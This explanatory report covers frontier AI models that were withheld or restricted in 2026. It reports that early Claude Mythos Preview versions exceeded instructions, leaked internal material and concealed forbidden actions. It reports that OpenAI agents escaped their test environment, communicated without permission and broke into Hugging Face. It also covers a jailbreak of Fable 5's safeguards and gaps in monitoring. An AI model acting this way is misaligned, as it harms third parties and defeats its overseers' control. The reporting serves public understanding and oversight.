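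A model that fails commercially can still be dangerous. A very large model may be too expensive to run for millions of customers but affordable to run for a few employees, or for a thief who has copied the weights. Arrakis was probably the least worrying of the three in this respect, since OpenAI meant it to match GPT-4 at a lower cost, not to surpass it. Behemoth is harder to judge because Meta published test scores for it but no safety results. If SemiAnalysis was right, Claude 3.5 Opus was safe enough for Anthropic to use and good enough to improve the company's main product, and Anthropic didn't release it to customers because it was more valuable for training other models.

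## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced but kept from the public

Anthropic has published far more about Claude Mythos Preview than is known about Arrakis or Claude 3.5 Opus. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, with a 244-page system card, and gave access only to selected organizations. It kept the model from the public mainly because Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

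### The leak

The public first heard of the model by accident, 12 days before its announcement. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft blog post about "Claude Mythos" was in an online file store that anyone could search. Nolan's second article that day, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and that staff had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open. Anthropic closed the store after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted the company. Anthropic blamed human error and said its own AI tools were not involved.

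In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, and that a small group would get it first to give defenders a head start. It also said it was waiting because the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. When Nolan asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with "early access customers".

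The leak probably had more effect on when the public learned of the model than on what Anthropic did with it, since the draft already described a restricted release. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 30 days.

### Internal use and the safety policy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the start of widespread internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to February 24. The company had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview's early results were strong enough to worry the company, and for the first time it held a model back for a 24-hour review, to check that it would not damage Anthropic's own systems.

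During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. They ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real requests from staff, looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and research leaders approved it for internal use.

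The review missed the worst behavior. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it shut down all similar jobs that other staff were running, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

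Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Such behavior is rare and mostly appears in long tasks, so a few people testing for one day were unlikely to see it. The incidents were minor, but METR had warned about this kind of pre-release harm.

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic used it to assess the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It judged that these risks remained low, though it was less confident about the last one than it had been for any earlier model. Cyberattacks, the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, were not among the risks it assessed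 under the policy.

### The evidence behind the decision

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

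An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports that the model improved most at writing exploits. The researchers used flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack, though. Anthropic noted in the system card that the test left out some of the browser's normal protections and that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws.

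Mythos Preview also did much better than Opus 4.6 on general tests of programming and mathematics. The table combines results from the system card with one from the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 83% | 67% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
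| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| A harder version of the same test (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 53.4% |
| Proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 97.6% | 42.3% |

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not specifically trained the model to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. If so, other developers' models will probably gain it too.

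Outsiders could not check most of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched at the announcement, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of some findings so that they could later prove they had made those findings. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws was therefore partly a projection from a small sample.

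The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. However, the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

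In that first evaluation, the model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version had completed it.

### Who received the model

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It chose the partners itself, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes them as a "hand-picked" group. The 11 launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Some partners had used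 the model for several weeks before the public announcement.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay.

Despite the restrictions, unauthorized users reached the model through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an April entry in an international database of AI incidents.

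The US government knew about the model, but access varied among its agencies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in April that the company had briefed the Trump administration. "The government has to know about this stuff," Clark said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). It is unclear whether the first briefing came before or after the leak.

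The agencies Anthropic briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos Preview by then, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

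The National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the department had been trying since February to cut off the company and make its suppliers do the same. CISA got full access only in June. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model, according to an official quoted in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

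The White House also tried to limit access to the model, telling Anthropic in late April that it opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An unnamed official cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing new partners with the government. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations, roughly twice as many as the White House had objected to. The company said it had worked closely with the government in the preceding weeks, which suggests that officials had come to accept a larger program.

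European Union bodies waited longer. In the spring, Anthropic declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported the refusal and noted that OpenAI had just offered the European Commission access to its new model. In late May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

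Days later, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission first confirmed in September that ENISA was testing a Mythos model. By then ENISA had Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but not the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

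### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and OpenAI had already been suspected of this motive over GPT-2 in 2019. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thought the comparison favored Anthropic because OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic could point to a specific danger, that anyone with a credit card could use the model to attack almost any software.

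Some security experts were less impressed. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. The model had found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Other skeptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had been released without causing a disaster.

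In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed these objections and the public evidence. Epoch AI had tested the model before the announcement. The review combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the likely range was wide, at 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

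Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received. Others used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. By June, Anthropic's partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. But they had received up to $100 million of free usage, so they were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

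Partners who praised the model gave mixed evidence. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported doing the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks, though it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. The advance in writing exploits supports the decision to restrict the model, since an exploit turns a known flaw into an attack. The announcement also gave the impression that only Mythos Preview could have found the very old flaws that attracted the most attention, but there was less evidence for that.

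### The objection to a private gatekeeper

Even people who accepted the danger could object to Anthropic choosing who got to prepare for it. Paul Timmers, a KU Leuven professor and former European Commission official, said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power" and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. Within the United States, too, access was uneven. In April, a bank that Anthropic had chosen could use the model, while CISA, the federal agency that advises banks on cyberattacks, could not.

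Organizations outside the program still got some protection. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, for example, everyone who installs the update benefits. But outside organizations could not use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software they had written themselves, such as a hospital's records system or a government's tax system.

Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to gain time. According to Fortune (2026), Clark said that the company had chosen some of the world's most important organizations so that they could find their own vulnerabilities, and that Mythos was not a "special model". In the announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread to other developers, possibly including careless ones. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups, invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access, and suggested that an independent body of companies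 and public agencies might eventually run such projects.

This is a good argument for starting with a small group, because giving the model to every defender would also have given it to attackers. It does not explain why a company should pick the group. Anthropic partly conceded this when it suggested an independent body, but in October 2026 security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access through a three-level program.

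### Public versions with safeguards

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public. It said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and that it hoped to eventually offer Mythos-class models to everyone.

That took two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic had priced Mythos Preview at $25 and $125, so the public model cost 60% less. The leaked draft had listed expense as one obstacle to a general release, so lower running costs, along with the safeguards, may have made the public version possible.

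The safeguards limited what customers could do. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 passed a broad range of biology questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic added measures to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for advanced AI research. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

Within days, a US government order forced both models offline, but Anthropic later continued the two lines. It still restricts the Mythos models, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but Anthropic should still have the weights because it promised to preserve them.

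## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: models withdrawn on a government order

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. By contrast, Anthropic itself had decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

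Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which only selected Project Glasswing partners could use.

### From release to shutdown

In the weeks before the release, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups try to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company told the government several times that it planned to release the model on June 9, and the government did not object. Demir (2026), summarizing Axios' reporting, cites a source who went further and said Anthropic had completed government testing and "received approval to deploy Fable". Both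 versions come from Anthropic's side. Testing was voluntary and no federal law required approval, so officials who raised no objection may not have thought they were approving the release.

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call they had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies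 called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

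The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the government's version. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious, and its sources say it asked for details so it could fix the problem. Both sides agree that company officials spent part of Friday arguing that the jailbreak was minor. They disagree on how much warning Anthropic had and whether government officials gave it enough information to act on.

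### How an order about foreigners reached people in the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technical information need an export license. Its rules also cover some transfers within the United States. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. It does apply to people on temporary work visas, including many AI researchers.

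BIS normally changes its rules in public, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a license. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

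Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in a BIS regulation, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain in the letter how either model created such a risk.

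Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A single prompt from a Canadian student in Boston could have broken the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the order's effects obvious to every customer. That is possible, but the threat of criminal penalties is enough to explain the shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

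### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal difficulty is that Fable 5's users never received the model's weights. They only sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

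Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce might respond that foreign companies could use a model's outputs for distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay objects that export law already deals with a similar case. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code but not the version that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from that version.

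Rozenshtein considers it arguable that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology, for example instructions needed to carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so this argument would justify the order only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

The order also reached further than the regulation it relied on, which concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. Lutnick required a license for foreigners everywhere, including in Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown calls this use of the regulation unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein thought there was at least a plausible legal framework.

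Their disagreement is narrower than it looks. The order was weakest for customers, who only typed prompts, and much stronger for foreign employees who could handle the weights, because the weights are the technology. An unreleased model has no customers, but it has weights and often foreign staff working on it. Export law might therefore apply more clearly to a secret model than it did to Fable 5.

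Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government's concern followed from Anthropic's own reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. A user who got around Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Sacks said the jailbreak made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

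Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave users very little. The company said it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The models tested included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

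Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Moussouris's opinion is more useful evidence than the letter because she had read the report, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

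The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence, which shows that one safeguard failed on a task weaker models could already do, but not that a user could reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government may have had other evidence. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set, which suggests that officials cared less about the particular flaws than about what a better jailbreak of this model might allow.

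A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain well why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which the public could not use. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. By that account, the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

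Critics also suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Sacks denied any connection. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told members of Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had made it, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought so and still worried about the model, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

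### A power Anthropic accepted, used in a way it rejected

In its statement on June 12, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay earlier that month, calling for outside assessments and protection against political favoritism. But the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence and no specific reasons in writing. It added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every model has such jailbreaks.

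That last argument is hard to answer. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say that no developer knows how to build them. A workable rule would need a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they leave to the attacker, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Anthropic drafted the proposal after the dispute, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so it also reflects how the company thinks officials should have judged its own case.

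The procedure is hard to defend even if the danger was real. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because an "is informed" letter does not require them to. A normal license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce therefore withdrew a model worldwide with less outside review than an application for a single export normally gets. Skipping that review is faster, which could matter a great deal if attackers were already using a jailbreak, but neither side has said that anyone was.

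### Partial return, then conditions

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The approved organizations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

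On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| Night of June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organizations on the government's list, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| July 1 | The public | The approved US organizations, with wider partner access still under discussion |

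In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Customers got the model back with this classifier added, which made it slightly more restricted. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

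- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

He also kept the power to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The first ground is so broad that Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose the right to offer the models abroad.

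The second commitment covers future models. Anthropic promised that when a new model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. The access should help officials learn about such models sooner, but that promise is tied to release, so it may not apply to a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

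Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No statute gave Commerce the job of approving AI models, and the executive order Trump signed on June 2 set up only a voluntary process. Kessler told Congress that developers who did not follow that process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

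### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

In a similar case, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request but without any published order. Reports on that model match an announcement that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company. In the announcement, made on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, a developer said that it had shown new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to "a small group of trusted partners". It had told the government who the partners were. The developer called the restriction short-term and expected a wider release within weeks.

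Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". His complaint suggests that officials influenced the choice of customers rather than just receiving a list of names. OpenAI also said the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, and a person familiar with that decision had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime" that no company would defy. A request made in those circumstances is hard to tell apart from an order. It is also harder than an order to challenge in court, because a customer who objects has no official decision to contest.

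Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using, while most of OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new one. Delaying a release disrupts less work than withdrawing a model, and it gives officials time to test. It also attracts less attention. If OpenAI had not announced the arrangement, the public might have assumed the delay was routine.

### What a withdrawal hides

Anthropic still had the weights of both models during the shutdown. Lutnick had restricted only foreigners' access, so employees who were US citizens or permanent residents could legally keep using them. Anthropic has not said how widely they did so, but it developed and tested new safeguards for Fable 5 then, which would have been difficult without running the model.

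The shutdown also made the government's claim harder to check. Independent researchers with a copy of Amazon's report could still test whether GPT-5.5 found the flaws it described, but they could no longer test whether the jailbreak got more harmful output from Fable 5. For more than two weeks, the evidence about what the jailbreak could unlock came only from the two parties to the dispute and the few people they gave access.

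Even the order was private at first. Anthropic announced it on the night it arrived, and Bloomberg published the government's letter four days later. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, who had tested the model, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who would decide when it could return. So six days after the order took effect, members of Congress, who oversee the department, did not know the basis for it. In his July testimony, Kessler answered a few questions about the process but gave no technical findings.

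People noticed this order because a popular product disappeared. A letter about an unreleased model could stop foreign employees from working on it without customers noticing. Commerce would know the model existed, but the public and Congress would find out only if Commerce or the developer chose to disclose it.

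## OpenAI's Internal Model 1: a research model exposed by a break-in

OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1. The public learned of it because OpenAI models left their test environment during internal tests in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Internal Model 1 carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

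In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company trained it, among other things, to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other AI agents. Only a few employees used it. Agents running on the model were active by June 26, when OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The published accounts do not show whether officials knew then that the company had a stronger model.

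### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI starts reinforcement learning on several research models, including Internal Model 1 | OpenAI's researchers | The public |
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages with others and agents reach the internet, both without permission | One internal team | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
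| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | Its security responders | Their leaders, who were unaware that agents were communicating |
| July 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion | OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public and law enforcement | Everyone, including OpenAI, as to whose model it was |
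| July 19 | A security alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems | OpenAI's security team | Hugging Face; OpenAI has not yet linked the two events |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its models to the break-in | Both companies | The public |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public, which hears of an unnamed model | Outsiders, as to what the model was for |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, which gets a name and a history | Outsiders, as to the model's size and test results |

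OpenAI therefore had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in. It had another on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

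Responders to the July 5 incident found that agents had taken control of an internal service, then shut the service down and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, about a flaw the agents had used. The responders' leaders still did not realize that agents were communicating on a large scale, although on-call staff had noticed the messages a week earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the break-in.

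OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. It is slightly more frank in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, where it writes that they "should have".

OpenAI already had a system that monitors what agents write while reasoning. It used the system on many training runs and most internal programming work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

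When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. The July 19 alert started a separate investigation at OpenAI. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and when they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it recognized two of the credentials from its own inquiry. Linking the attack to OpenAI's agents required evidence from both companies, so it might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion.

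Paganini (2026) summarizes a somewhat different account that Reuters published on July 24. Reuters's unnamed sources said that OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, after reading Hugging Face's post. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI later confirmed the main point in its own report, that the company did not notice the break-in until about a week after it ended.

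### What OpenAI told the authorities

Hugging Face went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible for the break-in. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which also summarizes Reuters' reporting, identifies the agency as the FBI.

It is less clear whom OpenAI told. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the company briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. OpenAI made the link only on July 20, so officials would have had at most about a day's notice of its role. A White House official confirmed on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

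There is no public evidence that OpenAI reported the break-in to law enforcement. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether the company had told federal authorities, and the bureau declined to comment. OpenAI had not answered similar questions by publication. In the technical report, OpenAI describes its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside advisers but mentions none with the police or a government agency, though it may have made some and left them out.

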